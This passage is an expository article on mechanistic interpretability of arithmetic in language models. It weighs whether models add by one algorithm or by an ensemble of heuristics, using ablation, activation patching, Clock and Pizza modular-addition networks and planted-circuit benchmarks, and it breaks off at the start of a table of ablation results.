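# Tests that separate one arithmetic algorithm from an ensemble of shortcuts in language models

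## Two explanations of model arithmetic that share one attention pattern

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Arithmetic in large language models is a standard test case because each sum has one right answer and researchers can generate as many sums as they need. Given "47+38=", a model such as Llama-3-8B (an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters) usually continues with "85" and writes out no working. Researchers disagree about how it gets the answer. The model may have learned a procedure for addition that it runs on every sum, or it may have learned many partial rules, each useful for some sums, and output whichever number has the most combined support from the active rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) defends the second explanation and calls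 it a "bag of heuristics".

The disagreement matters in practice because a general procedure should also work on sums that were absent from training, while a set of rules works only on the sums it covers. Both explanations predict the answer "85", so deciding between them requires experiments on the model's internals.

### The components and the basic tools

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first splits text into tokens. Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "47" is not split into digits. At each token position, the network holds a long vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

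Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head assigns weights to its own position and the earlier ones, and brings a weighted mix of information from those positions to its own. Heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron *i* has an activation h_i, a number that depends on the current residual stream, and a fixed output vector v_i. The MLP adds up the products:

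MLP output = h_1·v_1 + h_2·v_2 + … + h_n·v_n

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token. A neuron whose output vector points towards "85" therefore raises the logit of "85" whenever it is active.

To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation replaces the component's activation with zero, with an average over many prompts or with its value on some other prompt, and then lets the rest of the network run. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. In one example from Nikankin and colleagues, the model receives "226-68=", whose answer is 158, while a single component takes the activation it had on a different prompt, such as "21+17=", whose answer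 is 38. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, the component was carrying something on which the answer depends. Their score for the effect, which they took over from earlier work, averages two relative changes:

E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the patch, and P\* is the same probability after it. Relative changes can make small effects look large. For example, if the probability of 38 rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the first term is 99, although the model may still answer 158. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement on logits and found that the same components ranked highest.

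A circuit is a subset of components that accounts for most of a model's behaviour on a task. Faithfulness measures how much "most" is, as the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. For a circuit c in a model M, Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

where NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and ∅ stands for the model with every component ablated. Suppose total ablation leaves NL at 0.50, the circuit alone reaches 0.98, and the full model has 1. Faithfulness is then 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96.

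That is also the average they report for Llama-3-8B across the four arithmetic operations, but it does not mean that the circuit answers 96% of prompts correctly. If NL is 0.98 on a prompt, the circuit ranks another token above the correct one. Other researchers define faithfulness by accuracy, so figures from different papers shouldn't be compared without checking how each paper defines it.

### 47 + 38 worked both ways

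A *single algorithm* computes the same intermediate quantities in the same way for every input in a stated domain. An *ensemble of heuristics* consists of many partial rules, each active on a subset of inputs, whose contributions to the answer add up.

Column addition is the familiar example of a single algorithm. For 47+38, it adds the units, 7+8=15, keeps the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds the tens and the carry, 4+3+1=8, to get 85. It computes a units digit, a carry and a tens digit for every pair of two-digit numbers, including 12+31, where the carry is 0. A model that receives "47" as a single token would have to extract the digits before adding them in columns, but a procedure that never separates digits could satisfy the definition equally well.

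An ensemble might reach 85 with three rules, each of which adds one vote to every number that fits it. The first rule fits numbers from 80 to 89, the second fits numbers that end in 5, and the third fits numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Only 85 gets all three votes.

| Candidate | In 80–89 | Ends in 5 | Leaves 1 when divided by 4 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
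| 81 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 89 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 84 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These rules can help find the sum without knowing it in advance, because the rough sizes of the two operands suggest a range for the result and their last digits determine its last digit. In the first MLP of Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to these kinds of properties in a single number. One is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. Neurons in later layers can combine these features, and the researchers sorted most of the important later neurons into types such as ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

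Both explanations give the same answer to 47+38, but they predict different effects when a component fails. If the carry step fails, column addition gives 75 for 47+38 and 33 for 26+17, and it gets every sum with a carry wrong but no others. If the rule for 80–89 fails in the ensemble, 85 ties with 45, 65 and others at two votes each, while 26+17 is unaffected because that rule was never active there. A rule can also contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Without the remainder rule, the ensemble would still answer 47+38 correctly, since 85 would have two votes and no rival would have more than one.

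Neither definition depends on accuracy. A network can implement an algorithm noisily and make mistakes, and an ensemble with enough rules can be right on every sum in its range. Pure memorisation is the limiting case of an ensemble, with one rule for each sum. For operands from 0 to 300, the range Nikankin and colleagues used, memorising addition alone would require 301 × 301 = 90,601 rules.

Additive contributions are also not evidence for the ensemble. As the MLP formula shows, every transformer sums its neurons' outputs, whatever those neurons compute. An ensemble differs from a single algorithm because its rules cover different subsets of inputs and don't all rely on a common intermediate quantity.

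### Why the attention pattern fits both

Attention is a natural place to look first because it is easy to display. A picture for each head shows which positions the head reads from, and these pictures are unusually clean on arithmetic prompts. Researchers call the pattern across all the heads that matter for a task the task's attention signature.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) traced how arithmetic information moves through a model. They patched whole attention and MLP blocks in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and checked the results on three other models. Patching had large effects at the last token of the prompt, in the attention blocks of layers 11–18 and the MLPs around layer 20. To learn what each block carried, they added a control in which the operands changed but the result did not, such as 25+7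 and 14+18, which both make 32. In this control, the effect of patching the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply, while the effect of patching the attention blocks stayed about the same. They concluded that attention brings the operands and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs turn them into information about the result.

The control works well for separating operands from results, but it can't distinguish an exact result from a partial one. Because 25+7 and 14+18 both equal 32, a neuron for "result in 30–39" is as active on one prompt as on the other. So is a neuron for "result ends in 2", and so would be any component that represented 32 itself. All of them would lose their effect in the control, as the MLPs did.

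Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, head L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting from zero) passes information from the first operand to the last position, L2H2 does the same for the operator, and L15H13 for the second operand. For addition, six heads together with the MLPs reach a faithfulness of 0.97. When they blocked earlier attention from bringing information into the positions that these three heads read, the circuit's performance did not change. So L15H13 delivers information about the second operand alone, without a partial sum. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream could decode the correct answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards.

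*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) restricted the same model much more severely. Through layer 14, no token could receive information about the others, and the last token could then receive information from the rest in layers 15 and 16 only. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the prompts that the full model got right. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and accuracy was still 95.5% after the 59 least important were removed. The remaining five again included L16H21 and L15H13, which attend to the first and second operands, along with L15H3, which attends to the third.

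This success depended heavily on their ablation method. For the early layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over prompts that had the same token in the same position, which preserves the information that the prompt is a sum. Four simpler replacements, including the raw token embedding and an average over random tokens, all gave a faithfulness of zero. A researcher who had tried only those would have concluded that no such circuit existed. On sums of two numbers, the retained share was 85.4%, well below the share for sums of three.

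These results rule out one kind of algorithm spread over several positions, at least as a necessary part of the computation. A model that had to compute A+B at the position of B, store the subtotal there and add C afterwards would have failed when early communication was blocked. The results leave open what the MLPs do at the last position once the operands are there, because an algorithm and a rule for "result in 80–89" both need the operands in one place.

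An ensemble of shortcuts would fail as badly as a single algorithm after losing an operand head, because all of its rules would lose the same input. The collapse in accuracy is therefore not evidence for a single algorithm, although it can look like a chain of steps breaking. When Mamidanna and colleagues went on to remove the last few heads of their three-number circuit one after another, accuracy dropped from 93.0% to 64.5% and then to 8.5%.

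As McCormick (2025) explains, drawing on earlier work on transformer circuits, an attention head contains two largely independent computations. One determines which positions the head reads from, and the other determines what a position contributes if the head reads from it. The attention pattern shows only the result of the first. It doesn't show whether L16H21 passes on the size of 47, its last digit, its remainder on division by 4, or all of these, or what the MLPs do with that information.

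*Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small model trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock). In its second attention layer, the "=" position attends strongly to the two operands. The MLP that follows then adds them by a periodic method already known from other small networks, and its neurons' activations match the theoretical prediction almost exactly. This model therefore adds with one algorithm, but its attention does the same kind of routing that Nikankin and colleagues found in models that use a bag of heuristics.

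Researchers have also interpreted the routing in large models in different ways. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) found the familiar pattern in GPT-NeoX-20B, where attention passes on the inputs and MLPs aggregate them, but not in GPT-2 XL, which fails at simple arithmetic. The paper interprets its results as a sign of function-like processing, in which one operand serves as an argument that transforms the other. This resembles a procedure more than a bag of rules. But the contrast with GPT-2 XL shows only that the routing occurs alongside competence, as it would with any method of addition that needs both numbers.

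Routing can even change while the calculation stays much the same. The stripped-down circuit of Mamidanna and colleagues, almost perfect on plain sums in words ("The sum of A and B is"), fell to 0.5% on word problems about cookies and to 0.1% on a line of Python code containing the same addition. Yet Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found in the same model a compact set of later MLP neurons that serves symbols, word problems and code. The information seems to reach the last position by different routes and to be processed there by many of the same neurons. If so, neither a change in the attention pattern nor a constant pattern indicates whether the model uses one method of calculation or several.

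Work outside addition also suggests that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its effect on a task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected heads whose attention pattern looked right for a task, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ten random draws of equally many heads in the same layers. The study covered four tasks in three models of about 1 billion active parameters. The clearest reversal was in Pythia 1B on a task of matching names to cities ("X lives in …"), where ablating the five heads with the most suitable-looking pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%. Another task, closer to arithmetic, requires the model to complete a span of years with a later year than the first. Ablating the heads that attend to the first year lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, about 5 in OLMoE 1B-7B and less than 1 in OLMo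 1B. In OLMo 1B, the ablation still reduced the logit gap between right and wrong years from 5 to about 3, so the heads had an effect that the accuracy score did not capture.

Xu reports that no two of the twelve pairs share the same main causal group of heads at a comparable effect size. This result is weaker than it sounds, because some groups are specific to one task and could not have recurred in another. In OLMoE 1B-7B, heads that attend to the previous token were the main group on three of the four tasks, though their effect sizes differed. Comparing one task across three models is more informative, and the main group did change there. None of the four tasks is the addition of two numbers, and each model is a single training run. The study therefore does not cast doubt on L16H21 or L15H13, whose importance is supported by interventions. It does show why researchers need interventions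 and can't rely on how a head's pattern looks.

### What makes a test discriminate

A test discriminates between the two explanations if its outcome has clearly different probabilities under them. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

LR = P(outcome | ensemble) / P(outcome | single algorithm)

Suppose that attention heads that copy the operands to the last position would appear with probability 0.95 under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so finding these heads doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Finding them in ten models doesn't change the odds either, because each finding multiplies them by 1.

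Suppose an experiment removes the neurons of one supposed rule and checks whether the failures stay within the sums that the rule covers. If they would do so with probability 0.8 under an ensemble and 0.2 under a single algorithm, observing this gives a likelihood ratio of 4, and someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, in favour of the ensemble. The opposite outcome would have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4 and be equally strong evidence for a single algorithm. A second experiment with a ratio of 4 would bring the odds to 16 to 1, about 94%, but only if its errors were independent of the first experiment's. Two experiments that ablate neurons in the same way can easily both be wrong for the same reason.

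These probabilities are invented for illustration, and in practice they are the weak point. Researchers can't measure P(outcome | single algorithm) directly on large models, because nobody knows for certain which of them contain a single algorithm. They have to estimate it by judgement or by running the test on networks whose mechanism is already known. The estimate also depends on which versions of each explanation they have in mind, and two versions are especially awkward.

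A model might store one algorithm in redundant copies. If several groups of components each carry out the same step, removing one group may not affect the answers, and removing more may degrade them gradually, much as losing some rules degrades an ensemble. For a three-number task, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an MLP in layer 29 whose output points towards the correct answer but whose removal does not hurt performance. This MLP might be a spare copy of a necessary step, or it might only repeat an answer that earlier layers have already settled. Ablating it alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

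Redundancy can make an otherwise good test much less informative. Suppose the probability that removing a tenth of the components reduces accuracy only slightly is 0.7 under an ensemble and 0.1 under an algorithm that exists in one copy. The likelihood ratio is then 7. If half of the plausible algorithms are redundant and also produce this outcome with probability 0.7, the average probability across algorithms rises to 0.4 and the ratio drops to 1.75.

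The other awkward case is a set of partial rules that together compute the exact answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this in Llama-3.1-8B, where 28 neurons in one layer form clusters and each cluster computes the sum modulo its own period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron in the period-10 cluster is active on only some sums, so a researcher examining neurons one at a time would list it as a partial rule. The cluster as a whole supplies the last digit of the sum on every input, as the definition of a single algorithm requires of an intermediate quantity. Whether the mechanism counts as an ensemble or an algorithm therefore depends on whether it is described in terms of neurons or clusters, and a researcher who chooses between them after the experiment can justify either conclusion.

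## Small networks trained on modular addition, where the mechanism can be worked out

Before relying on a test's results for a model such as Llama-3-8B, researchers can check the test on a network whose mechanism they already know. They may know the mechanism because the network is small enough to analyze completely, or because they trained it to use a mechanism they chose.

The networks that researchers have analyzed most thoroughly perform modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 gives 2. The task has few enough inputs to check them all, such as 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs for p = 113.

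### The Clock algorithm

Place the numbers from 0 to p−1 on a circle, so that the number a sits at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours, and with k = 14 they lie 14 places apart. The network stores a as two coordinates:

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa))

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Sums beyond p need no special treatment, because an extra p adds k full turns and leads back to the same point. But the network holds coordinates, not angles, and it has to multiply them to get the coordinates of the sum:

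cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The same kind of identity compares the result with each candidate answer c:

logit(c) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so the c that equals a+b modulo p gets the highest logit. This last step needs only fixed weights, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate. The products of a's coordinates with b's are harder to compute. Attention can help, because a head multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the input.

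Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, and it learned to answer nearly all of the others correctly. It used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would have a logit of 1 and the runner-up 0.998. Several frequencies together separate the candidates much better. For example, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies right next to the correct one on the frequency-14 circle, but almost opposite it on the frequency-35 circle, where it scores −0.99. If all five frequencies have equal weight, this wrong answer gets a total of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

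The first evidence was that the embeddings had substantial components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these. Nanda and colleagues then examined the ten directions through which the MLP affects the logits, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. In each direction, the predicted function of a+b explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

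The researchers also altered the network's computation, because a good fit doesn't show that the network depends on what the formula describes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to right answers), while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from a uniform guess among 113 answers. Replacing 433 neurons with fitted formulas did not change accuracy.

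The same training run contains a known case of memorisation, the limiting case of an ensemble. The network first memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, removing those frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs, although the intact network's loss on training and test pairs stayed flat. The network began to generalise only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. It therefore held both mechanisms for thousands of epochs, and the change could not be detected from its accuracy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a related account for two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that the final solution does not need.

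The dependence on a few frequencies recurs across training runs. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained variants of this network with two separate vocabularies for the same numbers, under five combinations of tasks. In all 20 networks they analysed for each combination, removing the selected directions cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points. This kind of ablation shows that a network needs its circles, but not what it calculates with them.

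### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second calculation that starts from the same circular embeddings. Instead of multiplying coordinates, the network averages the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

This follows from the rules for adding two cosines or two sines. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum modulo p fall on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

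The line gives half the angle of the sum, and the sign of the first factor can flip the point to the other side of the centre. Absolute values deal with both problems. They discard the sign, and the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17, doubles the angle. MLP neurons that output zero for negative inputs can compute absolute values easily. The result is

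logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first depends on the difference between the operands and shrinks towards zero when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so their sums, 8 and 10, can't be distinguished in any later step. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still produce very weak logits. Using several circles solves the problem, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another.

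Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained with p = 59. In Model A they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally, and in Model B they left it trainable. Both models had circular embeddings. When they kept only one of Model A's circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula is wrong for Model A but still fits fairly well because the two formulas share a factor, so someone who had tried only that formula might have accepted it.

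A test that removes components and treats every failure confined to certain inputs as a sign of heuristics would misclassify Model A in the same experiment. With one circle, Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b. With three circles it reached 91.4%. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a−b, and three circles were enough for 100%. Removing circles from Model A therefore causes failures on a specific subset of inputs, as removing a rule from an ensemble of heuristics would. But each circle carries out the same calculation on every pair. Zhong and colleagues call this "ensembling", by which they mean that several variants of one algorithm compensate for each other's weak spots.

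### Two measures for telling them apart

Both models have circular embeddings and perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures that depend on the calculation in between. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each operand's embedding:

s = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between ∂logit(c)/∂E_a and ∂logit(c)/∂E_b

Pizza logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change has the same effect whichever operand receives it, and s is 1. In the Clock, the gradient with respect to the first operand's embedding points at the angle w(c−b), and the gradient with respect to the second's points at w(c−a). Their similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

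Distance irrelevance concerns the logit of the correct answer:

q = [average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a−b = d] / [standard deviation among all pairs]

In a Pizza network the difference a−b determines the correct logit, so the logit hardly varies among pairs with the same difference, and q is close to 0. In a Clock network the correct logit does not depend on the difference, so it should vary about as much among pairs with the same difference as among all pairs, and q should be close to 1. In a perfect Clock the correct logit would be identical on every input and q would be 0/0. The measure works on trained Clock networks only because their correct logits vary in other ways, mainly with a+b.

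| Measure | Pizza prediction | Model A | Clock prediction | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.334 |
| Distance irrelevance | near 0 | 0.17 | near 1 | 0.85 |

Model A is close to the ideal Pizza. Model B is further from the ideal Clock, particularly on the first measure.

Zhong and colleagues blended fixed and learned attention to see how one type gives way to the other. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1−α)J, where α is the attention rate and J is a matrix of ones. Most networks with a low rate scored as Pizzas and most with a high rate as Clocks, although all had perfect validation accuracy. The shift from Pizzas to Clocks occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks, perhaps because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

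Some networks fell between the two types, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these are hybrids in which some circles follow the Clock and others the Pizza. Most of the networks they trained fit neither type. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met their criterion for circular embeddings. Others had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves, and their algorithms remain largely unknown. Perfect accuracy, even on a very simple task, is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a familiar algorithm.

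Later results cast doubt on the measures. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, recomputed both on hundreds of networks. For gradient symmetricity, they used all of the roughly 205,000 combinations of a, b and c, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. The values for networks with fixed and learned attention overlapped on both measures. A third design, which had no attention and passed the two embeddings side by side into an MLP, scored at the Clock end of both scales, even though attention was supposed to do the Clock's multiplication.

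Their explanation starts from the input to a typical first-layer neuron, which is a sum of two waves:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

If the two phases φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, the layer contains only the sum of the embeddings, as in the Pizza. If the phases vary independently, the layer keeps separate information about each operand. They think the two measures mainly detect whether the phases match. They also examined the Clock model published by Zhong and colleagues and found that its first-layer inputs formed the same disc as in the Pizza model. They conclude from this that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

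This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their data. They report that some neurons in networks with learned attention also contain a wave in a+b, the Clock's defining quantity. In their own statistical comparison, the distributions of gradient symmetricity also differed strongly between the two attention types. The evidence supports a continuum better than either two distinct types or one.

### How many algorithms there are

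An earlier paper by much of the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), proposed that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. That algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the modulus 91 is 7 × 13. If a sum leaves 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it could only be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

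A prime modulus has no smaller factors to provide exact remainder classes, so the networks use approximate ones, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. On the frequency-14 circle for p = 113, the neighbours of 50 are 42 and 58. A neuron tuned to this part of the circle raises the scores of all three answers, and raises the scores of more distant numbers less. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the one that the groups have in common.

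McCracken and colleagues proved that a few frequencies suffice. If a network draws m frequencies at random for the modulus n, every wrong answer trails the right one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires 4 frequencies for n = 113 and 12 for a modulus of a million. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, although later transformer layers also needed waves in a+b.

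This makes algorithms harder to count, because the count depends on the level of description. A neuron in one of these networks fires for a simple numerical pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it, so it meets the definition of a heuristic neuron. The network of Nanda and colleagues contains hundreds of partial rules if we count by neuron, but five copies of one calculation if we count by frequency. Clock and Pizza networks all run the same algorithm at the level of description that McCracken and colleagues use. The neuron clusters that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B pose the same problem, but in these small networks the problem remains even though researchers can inspect the whole network.

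By the definition of a single algorithm, a test of a Clock network should treat the neurons that share a frequency as one unit, because together they supply cos(w(a+b)) for every pair (a, b). The more abstract description, the shared remainder scheme, does not determine whether a network's confidence depends on a−b, so it can't predict which inputs will fail when a circle is missing. The difference between Clock and Pizza therefore still matters for a test based on errors.

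### Networks with planted circuits

Reverse engineering can go wrong, as the dispute over the Clock shows. The alternative is to choose the mechanism first. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers with planted circuits. For 85 of them, they used a tool called Tracr to compile programs into transformer weights. Compiled networks look unnatural because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new networks to follow the same programs.

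During training, the researchers used activation patching. They trained the network to change its answer as the program would when the patched component corresponded to a variable in the program, and to leave its answer unchanged when the component lay outside the planted circuit. The second requirement was essential. Networks trained without it still matched the program when the researchers swapped the planted variables, but components outside the circuit also affected their output. These networks would have passed a test that checked only the hypothesised variables.

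The benchmark also exposes errors that depend on the type of ablation. In the 16 main networks, replacing a component outside the circuit with its average, or with its value on another input, changed at most 9% of outputs. Setting it to zero was far less reliable. In one task, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs, and zeroing the worst changed all of them. Zeroing can also miss components that matter. In another task, it had no measured effect on the circuit's own components, although swapping in activations from other inputs showed that the circuit was essential. The false alarms probably occur because an idle component may add a constant that later layers rely on. Zeroing removes this constant, while the other two replacements largely preserve it. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that some planted circuits may not be entirely accurate.

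They then compared five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and measures the effect, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based on circuits that researchers had identified by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. The scores measure how well a method separates circuit connections from the rest. They don't give an error rate for choosing between an algorithm and an ensemble, because each network contains a single algorithmic circuit. The benchmark can help estimate how often a test would produce a given outcome under a single algorithm, but a likelihood ratio also requires the corresponding estimate under an ensemble, which would have to come from networks with planted heuristics.

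These small networks are easier to test than pretrained language models because they perform one task, and training often continues until almost everything irrelevant to it has disappeared. In a language model, the components that contribute to sums also serve other purposes, so removing them may damage other abilities. Even with a small network, where they could check every pair of operands, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that even other modular operations are harder to analyse, because some have no known formula to look for. Gupta and colleagues therefore regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement. They argue that a method that fails on small, clean networks will not give faithful results on large ones, but a method that succeeds on small networks may still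 fail on large ones.

Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition because the sum does not wrap around. A circle of period 10 can give the last digit of 47+38, but it can't distinguish 85 from 75 or 95. Researchers have proposed Clock-like accounts of addition in pretrained models, but such a model also needs information about the size of the result, and modular addition offers no example of how a network would compute it.

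## Removing the neurons of one rule and checking which sums fail

If a model adds with many partial rules, disabling one of them should cause errors on the sums it covers and leave the rest alone. Nikankin and colleagues tested this prediction in four pretrained models, and their results are the main evidence for the bag of heuristics. They identified the neurons that matter for arithmetic, labelled each with the rules it seemed to implement, and removed neurons by label.

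### Finding the neurons that matter

The models were Llama-3-8B, the larger Llama-3-70B, and two older ones, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens (an operand, an operator, a second operand and "="), with no worked examples before it. The operands ran from 0 to 300, and the researchers dropped every prompt whose answer would not fit into a single token. The models differ greatly in accuracy on these prompts:

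| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two older models are misleadingly high, because the task is integer division and about half of the answers are 0.

The researchers used the patching score E on 100 correctly answered prompts per operation to find the Llama-3-8B circuit. Addition, subtraction and division each need only six attention heads, while multiplication needs 20 to reach a faithfulness of 0.90. The researchers then patched single neurons at the last position, in the MLPs from layer 16 onwards, and found that few had much effect. When they kept the 200 neurons with the strongest effects in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the others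 with their average activations, the circuit remained highly faithful. They analysed each operation separately because the important neurons vary. On average, only 54% of the combined neurons from two operations' sets appear in both.

Finding that a few neurons are enough for addition does not favour either a single algorithm or an ensemble of shortcuts. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which argues for a version of the Clock algorithm, reports that roughly 1% of neurons are enough for an 80% success rate when all the others are held at their average activation.

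### Labelling neurons with rules

Nikankin and colleagues identified several types of rule by inspecting activation patterns by eye. A rule can concern a range (150 to 180), a remainder (2 when divided by 5) or a digit pattern (a 6 in the tens place), in either an operand or the result. Other rules concern identical operands and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results such as 4, 5 and 7.

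An automatic procedure then compared every neuron with every rule. Let B be the set of prompts that satisfy the rule, and let A be an equally large set of the prompts on which the neuron is most active. The score is the overlap:

score = |A ∩ B| / |B|

A neuron receives the label if its score is at least 0.6. For neurons expected to raise the logit of the correct answer directly, the procedure first multiplies the activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to that answer. One neuron can receive several labels. For example, neuron 9208 in layer 31 most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, and its labels are "result in 240–270", "result in 250–300" and "result has 5 as its tens digit".

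The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers), but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the threshold of 0.6 is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron unrelated to a rule will still score about as high as the share of prompts that satisfy the rule. That share is 0.1 for "result ends in 5" but 0.5 for "first operand is even", so a slight preference for even numbers is enough to pass. Each neuron also has many chances to match a rule, since the list contains 83 remainder rules for each operand and 83 for the result. The researchers had no known labels to check against, so they chose 0.6 as a compromise between false matches and missed ones, and estimated the number of both by hand.

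The list of rule types also limits what the procedure can find. In column addition, a carry neuron would fire whenever the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more. This depends on both operands and can't be determined from the result alone, so no rule on the list describes it. Such a neuron would probably be among the 9% without a label.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the rule types by what people can recognise, and they suggest looking for a way to find the types without human judgement. They add that the unlabelled neurons might also turn out to belong to the bag of heuristics if researchers could work out what these neurons respond to. But the unlabelled neurons might just as well belong to an algorithm.

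### The two removal experiments

In the first experiment, the researchers set all neurons with a given label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 prompts that satisfy the rule and 100 that do not, all of which it had answered correctly before. Average accuracy in Llama-3-8B after the removal was as follows:

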